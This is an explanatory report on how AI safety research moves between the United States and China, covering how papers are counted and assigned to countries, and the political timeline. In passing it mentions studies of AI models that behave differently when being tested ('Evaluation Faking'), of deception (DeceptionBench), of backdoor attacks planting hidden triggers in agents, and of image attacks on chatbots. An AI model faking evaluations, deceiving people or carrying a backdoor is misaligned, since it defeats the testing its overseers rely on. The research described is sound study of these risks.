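# How AI safety research moves between the United States and China: the evidence

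## What counts as AI safety research, and what changed between the two countries

AI safety research is work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether through accidents, deliberate misuse or people losing control of a system. Researchers in the United States and China do a large part of it. They read and cite each other's papers, train models with each other's methods and sometimes write together, while their governments compete over the same technology. Attempts to measure this exchange mostly count papers, co-authors, citations, conference attendance and the methods named in the documents that companies publish with their models. Every such count depends on first deciding which papers belong to the field and which country each paper belongs to.

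### Safety and alignment

SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a typical piece of safety research. Researchers put the questions to a language model and check whether its answers are dangerous, without changing the model. More than 200 of the questions cover topics such as chemical and biological harm, cyberattack, malware and psychological manipulation.

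Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make a model's behaviour match what people intend. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers that a model gave to the same prompt. Developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. If people keep choosing a refusal over an answer that gives a recipe for nerve gas, the model learns to refuse.

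Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the Chinese field, used a wider scheme in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It sorted papers into alignment, robustness (how well a model withstands attack or disturbance), systemic safety (wider risks such as scientific misuse and deepfakes) and monitoring, which covers both interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and tests for hazardous abilities. Among its examples, a team from Tsinghua University and the company RealAI attacked the chatbots Bard and GPT-4V with doctored images, Tianjin University researchers built a test for "power-seeking" in models, and a Peking University group decoded a model's representation of beliefs from its internal activity.

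The same analysts counted only papers on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models plus narrow models with dangerous uses, such as those for bioengineering. They excluded autonomous weapons and papers on smaller models, even when those papers were relevant to safety. Concordia AI found little Chinese interpretability work, partly, it said, because much of that work uses models below the frontier. Comparing this Chinese figure with an American count that included smaller models would show a gap caused partly by the different rules.

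### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking researchers usually separate safety, which concerns harm an AI system may cause, from security, which concerns protecting the system from attack or theft. Chinese has one word for both, 安全 (*anquan*), so 人工智能安全 can mean "AI safety", "AI security" or both. Concordia AI's analysts wrote "AI safety/security" where they could not tell which was meant. They excluded the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data security and the physical security of facilities, but included the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons, and resistance to adversarial attack.

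Official Chinese usage of "AI safety" also covers political content. In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, described a standard from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and guard against 31 listed risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity.

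Suppose a Beijing team publishes a paper called 大模型安全评测, "*anquan* evaluation of large models", and most of its questions come from such a bank, with a few on explosives and malware. A search of Chinese titles for 安全 finds it, and a broad tally of work on harmful output includes it. An analyst interested in frontier risks may leave it out because so few of its questions test dangerous abilities. If the team translates the title into English as "security evaluation", a search for "AI safety" misses it.

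Some papers are borderline cases. FLAMES, another Shanghai AI Laboratory benchmark, tests ordinary harmlessness together with Chinese values such as harmony, and Concordia AI included it. Concordia AI also included a study by Peking University and WeChat AI of backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger in an AI agent. Many English-speaking researchers would classify that study as security research.

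Analysts disagree about how much the political reading of 安全 should worry someone counting papers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, saw in it a "surprising consensus" with American developers. Colville objected that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the regulator's standard, so "safety" in the pledge probably means what it means in the standard. His evidence is good on what a company must do before it may release a chatbot in China, but much weaker on what a university team means by 安全 in a title. The papers that Concordia AI collected suggest that many teams mean roughly what their American colleagues mean.

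Official usage is also changing. In *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports Concordia AI's more recent finding that Chinese concern has shifted from what systems can say towards what they can do. A keyword search from 2020 to 2026 may therefore pick up a change in what the word means as well as a change in the research.

### How a paper gets a country

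Most datasets assign a paper to a country by the institutions its authors list, not by their nationality. Bibliographic databases match each institution to a register that gives its country. A Chinese citizen studying for a doctorate at Stanford therefore counts as American. A joint paper has at least one author affiliated in the United States and at least one in China. If two colleagues at a Beijing laboratory keep writing together after one moves to a Californian institution, their new papers count as joint.

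The counting method also affects each country's total. A paper might have five authors, with three at Tsinghua, one at Stanford, and one affiliated with both. Under whole counting, each country gets one paper, so the national totals add up to more than the number of papers. Under fractional counting, each author gets a fifth of the credit, and the fifth belonging to the author with two affiliations is split evenly between the countries. China gets 3.5/5, or 0.7, and the United States gets 0.3.

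Dual affiliation can also determine whether a paper counts as joint. Without the Stanford author in the example, the only American link would be one person's second address. A database that records every address would count the paper as joint, while one that keeps only the first may count it as purely Chinese. The second address may reflect a real second laboratory or a visit that ended a year earlier.

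Hong Kong has its own code in the international standard for country names, so analysts must decide whether to count it with mainland China. Concordia AI's review includes a group led by Ma Yi at the University of Hong Kong and a team involving the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, whose campus is on the mainland. An analyst who counts Hong Kong separately would probably exclude the first group from the mainland total and include the second, provided the software matches institutions by address rather than name.

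Companies are harder to assign to a country. Microsoft Research Asia is an American company's laboratory in Beijing. Concordia AI lists it among 11 key Chinese safety groups, which is consistent with its location. Its researchers wrote a preprint on the misuse of AI in chemistry with the University of Science and Technology of China. The preprint is domestic Chinese work if classified by the laboratory's location, but a Chinese-American collaboration if classified by its ownership. If the laboratory writes a paper with Microsoft colleagues near Seattle, that paper is a joint one by location, even though everyone who wrote it works for Microsoft.

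ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the reverse case. Its Responsible AI team is also on the list of 11, but Concordia AI left it off the map of where the groups work because researchers in the United States had done the safety work. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, included one of the team's papers, on making a model "unlearn" things it learned in training, in a list of the best safety papers of 2023. Because the people who did the work were already in the United States, the listing doesn't show research done in China gaining notice there.

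Counting both companies' teams as Chinese is reasonable in a survey of everything with a tie to China. But it is a poor way to measure exchange, because it assigns to one country the workplaces where the two research communities overlap.

### Five meanings of "flow"

People who speak of research flowing between the two countries can mean at least five things, and each leaves its own kind of record.

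| What researchers do | Trace it leaves | What the trace misses |
|---|---|---|
| Write together | Author lines with addresses in both countries | Joint work that never becomes a paper |
| Cite | Reference lists | Reading without citing, and citing out of courtesy |
| Adopt a method | Developers' technical reports, published code | Methods that a developer uses and does not name |
| Meet | Programmes, attendance lists, joint statements | What anyone learned there |
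| Translate | Translated papers, summaries, newsletters | Readers who go straight to the original |

Ideas can spread between the two countries without adding to the count of joint papers. Constitutional AI is a method from the American developer Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and the International Digital Economy Academy, a Chinese institute, set out to improve on it with a library of safety guidelines that they combine with the model's inputs. Their preprint shows that an American idea reached Beijing, but it does not count as a joint paper when papers are classified by institutional address.

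Counts of research papers can also miss fairly strong collaboration between the two countries. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, an international standards body, released two standards on testing the security of generative AI. Employees of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, wrote most of one standard, and contributors and reviewers across the two included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Baidu and Tencent.

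### The political events, 2018 to 2026

Researchers who chart these traces usually compare them with the events below. In 2022 the China Initiative ended, the chip controls began and OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in January 2023 China reopened its borders after the pandemic. Because these events came so close together, it is hard to tell from a chart which of them caused a change in 2023.

- November 2018 to February 2022: the US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and technology theft. Its prosecutors also charged academics with concealing Chinese ties.
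- 7 October 2022: the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. It tightened the rules a year later.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first intergovernmental talks on AI, which Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed on in November 2023. No second round followed.
- 9 July 2024: OpenAI began to block access from China to the interface through which other software uses its models. It had never offered ChatGPT there.
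- September 2025: Anthropic closed its services to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. This rule follows ownership, the fact that affiliation data do not record.
- May, September and November 2026: Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen.
- October 2026: Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter, analysed new Chinese export controls on AI.
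- November 2026: Washington imposed further curbs on Chinese access to advanced chips, as The Straits Times reported in *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

Official talks on AI safety stopped for two years after Geneva, according to Thorbecke. During that time, Biden and Xi still agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new dialogue dates from the Beijing summit, and Concordia AI's newsletter reported its launch on 22 May 2026.

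The first round took place in September as part of the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents at a session in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc also reported that the parties kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

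Days later, the presidents agreed on both the dialogue and a channel for incidents, Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). The two governments' statements, printed side by side in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except in the dialogue's name. The Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the American text calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology. A search of official documents for "AI" will now miss some of the American ones.

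On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Methods for testing models are safety research, so such an exchange would make the dialogue itself a channel for it. The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November had a vaguer outcome. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains this.

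UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's second round. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column on what the talks should cover next, listed it as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of the round by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

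## Counts of safety papers from each country

Two organisations have counted safety papers and explained their methods. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University in Washington, counts papers from the whole world, using a broad definition and software to sort them. Concordia AI, the Beijing group, counts only Chinese papers, using a narrow definition and picking them by hand. Mostly because their counting rules differ, ETO's method finds thousands of Chinese safety papers from a six-year period, while Concordia AI's found about 130 in its first 13 months.

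### How each organisation builds its set

ETO finds safety papers in its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of hundreds of millions of articles. Its staff wrote a deliberately broad definition that includes AI safety, AI security and related concerns. They then trained a classifier, a machine-learning model that learns from labelled examples, to find the articles that fit. ETO uses only articles with English titles and abstracts. It uses whole counting, so a joint paper counts for both countries.

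The definition is very broad in practice. The prominent clusters ETO found within the field included data poisoning (planting corrupted examples in a model's training data), algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and the detection of inputs unlike anything in the training data. Many people who work on frontier AI would call only some of this safety research.

For *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's analysts collected preprints and published papers from April 2023 to May 2024 that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. They left out papers on models below the frontier because they wanted a set they could be confident about. For general models, they gave GPT-3 as an example below the frontier threshold, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples above it.

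Four invented papers show how far apart the two procedures are.

| Paper | ETO | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| A Tsinghua team protects a small image classifier against doctored pictures | Counts it for China | Leaves it out, because the model is too small |
| A Peking University team checks a credit-scoring program for bias against women | Counts it for China | Leaves it out |
| A Shanghai team tests whether a large language model will help to write malware, and publishes only in Chinese | Leaves it out | Could include it |
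| A Stanford group attacks a large language model, with one junior co-author at Fudan University | Counts it for both countries | Probably leaves it out, because the Chinese contribution is small |

### The American and Chinese shares

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that about 45,000 AI safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. Annual output grew by 312% over those years, but safety remained a small fraction of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too.

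Authors at American organisations contributed to 30% of the 45,000 articles, compared with 18% for European organisations and 12% for Chinese ones. That is about 13,500 American articles and 5,400 Chinese ones, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. ETO also found that Chinese authors tend to have a smaller presence in safety research than in AI research overall, although China still ranks second in the world.

The gap looks wider among the most cited articles, which ETO defines as the top tenth of each year's publications. American authors contributed to 44% of these and Chinese authors to 18%. A tenth of the 45,000 articles is 4,500, so American authors contributed to about 1,980 highly cited articles and Chinese authors to about 810. Each figure is about 15% of that country's total output, so a Chinese safety paper was about as likely as an American one to reach the top tenth. The United States leads among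 highly cited papers because it publishes more papers, and the figures don't show that the average American paper has more influence.

Two factors may inflate the Chinese rate. Some of the successful Chinese papers have American co-authors and count for both countries. The English-language filter also removes papers that Chinese researchers wrote only for readers in China, which would probably have received fewer citations in an international database.

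The ranking by institution is more lopsided. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most safety articles. Tsinghua came fifth, and every other institution in the top ten was American. When ETO ranked institutions by highly cited articles alone, the Chinese Academy of Sciences entered the top ten.

### The apparent American decline

A year earlier, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covered 2017 to 2022 and found a much higher American share.

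| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 |
| American share | 40% | 30% |
| Chinese share | 12% | 12% |
| European share | 19% | 18% |
| American share of the most cited | 58% | 44% |
| Chinese share of the most cited | 20% | 18% |
| European share of the most cited | 15% | 17% |
| Average citations per article | 33 | 28 |

ETO did not present the one-year fall from 58% to 44% as a striking trend. Its analysts wrote that American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to European ones, and that the difference might not be meaningful because the numbers are rough. But in the published figures, the American lead over Europe among the most cited articles shrank from 43 points to 27. ETO did not explain the fall, or why its description differs from the figures.

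ETO's data seems to have changed more than the research did. The two periods share the years 2018 to 2022, and the second replaces 2017 with 2023. If ETO had used the same records and classifier for both, the rise in the total from 30,000 to 45,000 would mean that 2023 had 15,000 more articles than 2017. The American total rose from 12,000 (40% of 30,000) to 13,500 (30% of 45,000), so 2023 would have had only 1,500 more American articles than 2017.

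ETO reported that the number of articles grew 315% between 2017 and 2022. If that growth was steady, there were roughly 2,200 articles in 2017 and about 17,000 in 2023. Even if half of the 2017 articles were American, only about 2,600 of the 2023 articles, or 15%, would have been. It is very hard to believe that the American share fell that far in the year after ChatGPT's release, having averaged 40% over the previous six years.

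A revision of the underlying records is a likelier cause. ETO had just spent several months improving and updating its research data when it published the 2017–2022 figures, and it may well have continued. The American, European and Chinese shares add up to 71% in the older figures and 60% in the newer ones, so a larger share of the newer set comes from other countries or has no recorded country. ETO warns that some articles lack this information. Missing records could lower the American share even if who was writing had not changed, but most of them would have to be for American articles, since the Chinese share stayed at 12%.

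ETO may have recalculated the older period with its newer data before comparing the two, but this is a guess. It would explain why its analysts saw a change of only a couple of points, and it would make the 58% figure obsolete. It is safest to use 44% and 18% as estimates for 2018–2023 and to draw no trend from the two posts. ETO appears not to have updated the analysis since, so its figures stop before most of the recent growth in Chinese work.

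### Concordia AI's monthly series

In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI counted an average of 6 frontier safety papers a month over seven months of 2023, then nearly 15 a month over the six months to spring 2024, for a total of about 130.

Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of its report on 14 July, along with a website for exploring its database. According to The Korea Times, the report shows that China's monthly output of safety papers rose roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Output rose from around 36 papers to 57, according to *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

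The 60% rise compares two months, and monthly counts of this size vary by chance. If both figures are plain counts, they are compatible with a true rise of anywhere from about 5% to 140%. The evidence for a longer-term rise is much stronger, since output grew more than ninefold in under three years, from 6 papers a month to 57. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), the podcast host Nathan Labenz describes a rise of more than tenfold because he starts from "a couple papers a month" in 2023, which is lower than Concordia AI's own average for most of that year.

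It is less clear how much of this growth reflects a new interest in safety. Concordia AI's series doesn't include the total number of papers. If Chinese research on large models also grew ninefold over the same years, the share that deals with safety didn't change. Similarly, safety research in ETO's data grew fourfold but still made up about 2% of AI research.

The frontier rule may also have produced some of the growth. In early 2023 relatively few university laboratories worked with a model above Concordia AI's threshold, but by 2026 a research group could download dozens of such models. A team whose study was once excluded because it tested a defence on a small model could run the same study on a newer model and be counted. Unless Concordia AI raises the threshold as models improve, its series will partly measure how easy capable models have become to obtain. If it does raise the threshold,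 it will be counting papers from different years by different standards.

Nobody has published a matching American series. Labenz asked chatbots for a rough comparison, and their estimates ranged from 50 to a few hundred safety papers a month from the United States or the English-speaking world. China has already caught up if the lowest estimate is right, and produces perhaps a fifth as many papers if the highest is. Labenz called paper volume a crude measure. The chatbots' estimates aren't counts, so they aren't directly comparable to Concordia AI's figures.

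### Research groups and topics

Concordia AI also used its set of papers to identify the leading Chinese groups in the field. It treated the last two or three names on each paper as "anchor" authors, because in many sciences the senior researcher who guided a project is listed last. A group counted as key if at least one member was an anchor author on at least three frontier safety papers.

Eleven groups met the threshold in *The State of AI Safety in China*, down from 13 in the October 2023 edition. The drop reflects changes to Concordia AI's list, not a decline. Concordia AI raised the threshold, removed five groups with too few recent papers, merged two at Tsinghua because Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both, and added four. Its analysts believed that the number of interested groups was growing. If they keep the threshold at three papers while output rises to 50 a month, many more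 groups will qualify, and that increase will be just as hard to interpret.

A professor who runs a large group and is listed last on all its papers will meet the rule easily, but a laboratory that produced ten papers will not if five senior people each guided two of them. The rule also fails wherever authors list themselves alphabetically.

The analysts judged quality by whether the anchor authors had won or been in the running for a best-paper award at a major machine-learning conference, or appeared in a Stanford list of the top 2% of scientists by citations. Eight of the 11 groups had someone with at least one of these honours. Concordia AI fairly called the measures incomplete and lagging. An award for work on translation or computer vision shows that a researcher is able, but it is little evidence of the quality of their safety papers.

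Most of the 11 groups are in universities, and a few are in companies and state-backed laboratories. The largest contributor may be the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*.

Alignment was the most common topic in the 2024 set and interpretability was rare, partly because of how the papers were sorted. Concordia AI's alignment category is broad and includes work on making a model forget what it has learned, on whether a model's values carry over from one language to another, and on teaching groups of AI agents to follow social norms. The frontier rule excludes work on small models, and including that work would raise the interpretability count.

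Interpretability work on larger models has since appeared. Labenz picks out two papers from March 2026, *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* and *SafeSeek*, which looks for the internal components that produce a model's safe behaviour. Two papers are too few to show what share of the field now consists of interpretability work.

Safety testing has shifted towards the dangers that worry frontier researchers. Earlier tests had concentrated on toxic language and bias, but in 2024 the analysts saw more attention to power-seeking and to chemical or biological misuse. By the end of that year Concordia AI had documented more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations. Labenz's examples from the following months include *Evaluation Faking* (2025), about models that behave differently when they are being tested, and *DeceptionBench* (2025), a set of tests for deceptive behaviour.

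### Why the two series cannot be joined

ETO's and Concordia AI's counts are too different to be joined into a continuous history of Chinese safety research, even though ETO's data end in 2023 and Concordia AI's begin that April. ETO's 5,400 Chinese articles over six years average 75 a month, and the figure for 2023 must be well above that because output was rising. Concordia AI's count averages 6 a month for most of 2023. A chart joining the two would show a spurious fall of more than 90% in spring 2023, followed by a three-year recovery.

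Scaling one series to fit the other doesn't work either. Multiplying Concordia AI's figures by about 12 to match ETO's assumes that frontier papers make up a constant proportion of all safety papers, but that proportion has almost certainly risen since ChatGPT's release as researchers moved to large language models. For the same reason, ETO's ratio of two and a half American papers to one Chinese paper doesn't apply to frontier safety. The true ratio there could be higher or lower, and it can't be determined from either dataset.

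### What the counts miss or wrongly include

ETO says its classifier produces false positives, which are articles it labels as safety research when they are not. Even a low error rate matters because safety is such a small part of AI research. If 45,000 articles are 2% of the total, the total is about 2.25 million. Take a made-up error rate in which the classifier mislabels one in every 200 of the roughly 2.2 million non-safety articles. About 11,000 of the 45,000 articles, or a quarter, would then be false positives.

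These errors would also distort the national shares. Chinese authors account for a larger share of AI research as a whole than of safety research, so ordinary AI papers wrongly counted as safety papers would tend to raise the Chinese share and lower the American one.

ETO leaves out papers that appear only in Chinese, so its 12% figure is too low by an unknown amount. The gap is probably largest in work on content control, which serves Chinese regulators and the companies they regulate, and smallest in work on frontier risks, where Chinese researchers want foreign colleagues to read their papers.

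Both organisations miss what companies do and don't publish. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine of those results were available by launch. SemiAnalysis noted that the companies could have run tests privately.

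Concordia AI's figure on the same question looks much better. Five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results alongside at least one release over the past year, according to The Korea Times. The two findings are compatible because Concordia AI counted companies and SemiAnalysis counted models. A company that published results for only one of its 50 models would count as reporting in the first figure, but 49 of its models would count as unreported in the second. SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American developers, so its review can't show which country's companies withhold more of their safety work.

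A database of academic articles will also miss a good deal of the American work done outside the companies, and nobody has measured how much. Much of the American field grew up in independent non-profits, as Labenz points out, while the comparable Chinese work is done in universities. University researchers need papers for their careers, but non-profits can publish on their own websites. METR, a Californian organisation that tests what AI systems can do, releases many of its findings that way.

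## Papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. But they collaborate less often than the two countries' output would predict, and that shortfall grew for two decades. Analysts who call the collaboration healthy tend to cite the number of joint papers, while those who see a decline tend to cite figures adjusted for each country's output. There is much less evidence on AI safety research alone.

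### Three measures of joint work

The simplest measure is the number of joint papers in a year, but it tends to rise whenever the whole field grows. Dividing it by the total number of papers gives the joint share, which removes the effect of general growth. The collaboration index also allows for how much each country publishes:

collaboration index = (joint papers × all papers) ÷ (US papers × Chinese papers)

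Suppose 30% of papers have an American author and 12% have a Chinese one. If the two were unrelated, 12% of the American papers would also have a Chinese author, so 3.6% of all papers (0.30 × 0.12) would be joint. The index divides the actual share of joint papers by this expected share. An index of 1 means American and Chinese researchers write together as often as chance would predict, and 0.5 means half as often.

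Most papers have authors from only one country, because colleagues share a workplace, a language and a source of funds. Two distant countries will therefore usually write fewer papers together than chance would predict and score below 1, so a change in their index is more informative than its level.

The measures can move in different directions, as in this invented example. The starting year has 500,000 papers, of which 100,000 are American, 100,000 are Chinese and 10,000 are joint.

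| What changes | Joint papers | Joint share of all papers | Collaboration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting year) | 10,000 | 2.0% | 0.50 |
| Every figure doubles | 20,000 | 2.0% | 0.50 |
| Only China's output doubles | 10,000 | 1.7% | 0.30 |
| Only other countries' output doubles | 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.81 |

If China's output of papers doubled while American output stayed the same and the number of joint papers stayed at 10,000, one analyst could truthfully report that collaboration was steady and another that it had fallen by 40%, depending on the measure. A tenth of American papers would still have a Chinese co-author, but the share of Chinese papers with an American co-author would have fallen from a tenth to a twentieth.

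Dror Poleg, who runs a dashboard of research and economic data, finds in *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* that China appeared on roughly twice as many indexed AI papers as the United States in 2025. The number of joint papers would have had to grow very quickly to keep the index from falling.

The last row of the table shows a weakness of the index, which rises from 0.50 to 0.81 although no American or Chinese researcher has done anything differently. This could easily happen in safety research, where India's annual output grew by 1,481% between 2019 and 2024 in ETO's data.

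### How many joint safety papers to expect

ETO counts 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, of which 30% have American authors and 12% have Chinese authors. If American and Chinese authorship were independent, about 1,620 articles (45,000 × 0.30 × 0.12) would be joint, or 30% of all Chinese safety articles.

The estimate is fairly stable across ETO's editions. It was 1,440 for 2017 to 2022. ETO's Research Almanac, a set of online pages on research topics, now covers 2019 to 2024 and lists 11,829 American safety articles (21% of the total) and 6,772 Chinese ones (12%). These figures imply about 56,400 articles in total, of which 1,420 would be expected to be joint. The total is nearly twice that of the oldest edition, but the American share is about half as large, so the two changes cancel out.

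The newest figures also strengthen the case that ETO's records have changed. American authors had about 13,500 articles in 2018–2023 but only 11,829 in 2019–2024. According to the Almanac, annual American output grew 66% between 2019 and 2024, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total. The drop could come from a revision of the data, but not from a real change in who writes safety papers.

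According to the *Documentation* for its cross-border dataset, ETO counts the papers that each pair of countries publishes together each year in eight fields, including AI safety. The counts are in downloadable tables and in an interactive tool, the Country Activity Tracker. Neither the Almanac's page on safety nor ETO's two posts on the subject includes the American-Chinese figure, and nobody appears to have published an index based on it.

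The index is the sum of the yearly counts of joint articles for 2018 to 2023, divided by 1,620. A sum of 810 would give an index of 0.5, and 1,620 would give 1. The highest possible value would be 3.3, if all 5,400 Chinese articles had an American co-author.

The two numbers must come from the same edition of the data, since ETO's revisions could otherwise change the result. ETO omits any year in which a pair of countries published fewer than 25 joint papers, and marks recent years as incomplete when records are still arriving. Articles with no recorded country also affect the index. If 5,000 of the 45,000 had none, the expected number of joint articles would be 13,500 × 5,400 ÷ 40,000, or about 1,820, and 810 joint articles would give an index of 0.44 instead of 0.5.

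Rates of joint publication in AI research as a whole don't give a reliable estimate of the number of joint safety papers. In *Artificial Intelligence Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2023), the National Science Board, which sets policy for America's National Science Foundation, counted 13,631 joint AI papers from 2003 to 2022, or 10% of American AI papers and 5% of Chinese ones. Applying the American rate to ETO's count of American safety articles gives about 1,380 joint papers, while applying the Chinese rate to its count of Chinese ones gives 270. The estimates differ fivefold because the United States has more safety articles than China but only about half as many AI papers in the board's data.

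### Joint papers across all of AI

The best-known counts of joint papers come from the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. According to Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022), researchers in the two countries published 9,660 joint AI papers in 2021, five times as many as in 2010. The next most prolific pair, the United States and Britain, published 3,560.

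The 2021 figure was slightly below the 2019 peak and also below the 2020 figure, which was over 10,000 according to eMarketer's *Collaborations falter as US, China compete for AI dominance*. Raymond Perrault, who co-chaired the AI Index committee, said it was unclear whether the dip came from a lag in the data, a temporary disruption or a more fundamental change. Collaboration between most other countries, including the United States, Canada and European countries, had also dipped slightly, so at least part of the fall was probably unrelated to China.

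In ETO's data, joint AI papers rose by about 3% between 2020 and 2021, more slowly than before. ETO contrasted this with a Japanese government report, which found that joint papers by American and Chinese researchers in all sciences fell by 5% in 2021, while international papers overall rose by 7%.

Stanford and ETO may disagree about joint AI work in 2021 because databases take time to add papers, which makes recent years look smaller than they are. Stanford published its figure in March 2022, less than three months after the year ended. Adding the missing papers could easily erase a fall of a few per cent. The safest conclusion is that rapid growth in joint AI work ended around 2019 to 2021.

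The levels in these series aren't comparable. The National Science Board's total for 20 years is less than one and a half times Stanford's count for 2021 alone. The board counted a much narrower set of papers, only those from selected journals and conference proceedings that the Scopus database classifies as AI.

Even so, the board's data show that the index for all AI is well below 1. The index can also be calculated by dividing the share of American papers with a Chinese co-author, which is 10%, by China's share of all papers, which the board's article doesn't give. Stanford put China's share of AI journal articles at 27.5% in 2021, which would make the index about 0.4. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues) puts China's share of AI papers from 2000 to 2021 at 17.7%, which would make it about 0.6. These index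 values are rough because they mix databases and periods, but the index could reach 1 only if China produced about a tenth of the world's AI papers, far less than either published share.

The National Science Board uses a different index, which compares countries only on their international papers. In a hypothetical world with 100,000 papers, of which 30,000 are American, 30,000 are Chinese and 3,000 are joint, the index defined above is 0.33. If 20,000 of the papers are international, including 9,000 with American authors and 7,000 with Chinese authors, then a third of the American international papers have a Chinese co-author. Chinese authors appear on 35% of all international papers, so the board's index is 0.95. The first index shows that American and Chinese researchers write together much less than chance would predict, and the second shows that, when they work with foreigners, they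 choose each other about as often as expected. Both indexes are valid, but readers can't interpret "the collaboration index" in an article that doesn't give its formula.

Less information is available about the years after 2021. A report by the research technology company Digital Science, which used data up to 2024, found that China was the strongest AI collaborator of researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union (Ellis, 2025, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*). This finding is compatible with a large decline in collaboration, because joint papers by American and Chinese researchers could have fallen by 60% from their 2021 level and still outnumbered the 2021 total for American and British researchers.

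In *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, analysed more than 7 million papers on 74 critical technologies, not just AI. It found that joint work by American and Chinese researchers peaked in 2019 and then clearly declined. American scientists were involved in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, but in only slightly more than one in four by the latest data.

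To correct for growth, ASPI calculated a "collaboration intensity". It weighted each joint paper by its mix of authors, so a paper with one American and one Chinese author counts for more than one that also has three Germans. It then divided the total by the geometric mean of the two countries' outputs (the square root of their product). Unlike the collaboration index, this measure leaves out the world total, so rapid growth in India wouldn't change it, but China's own growth still lowers it. ASPI found that intensity between the two countries was drifting back to its 2005 level.

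ASPI's results may not hold for AI, since joint AI papers grew in ETO's data for 2021 while joint papers in science as a whole fell. A study confined to AI also describes a split, however. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million publications from 2000 to 2025 and divided the period into four phases:

- 2000–2009: a network led by Western countries
- 2010–2016: China's rise and the emergence of two centres
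- 2017–2021: peak collaboration despite political strain
- 2022–2025: "strategic bifurcation"

A study of the worldwide network of AI collaboration found that China publishes more papers, while the United States keeps more influence over the network's structure. The study's term "bifurcation" describes the whole network, which can split into two camps even if the number of joint papers by American and Chinese researchers stays the same. This would happen if each country gained other partners more quickly. The study is good evidence that the pattern of AI collaboration changed after 2021, but the label alone doesn't establish that researchers in the two countries wrote fewer papers together.

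### Comparing real collaboration with random networks

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) used a more elaborate method to find the expected number of joint papers. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, they generated many simulated versions of world science and compared them with the real one, using nearly 2 million AI articles from OpenAlex, an open bibliographic database.

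For each year, they drew a network in which every country is a point. A line connects two countries if they published any joint papers, and its weight is the number of those papers. They then generated 500 random networks for the year. On average, each country in these networks keeps its real number of partner countries and its real total of international joint papers, but who works with whom is otherwise random. The mean across the 500 networks gives the expected number of joint papers for each pair. The score for a pair is:

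z = (observed joint papers − expected joint papers) ÷ standard deviation across the random networks

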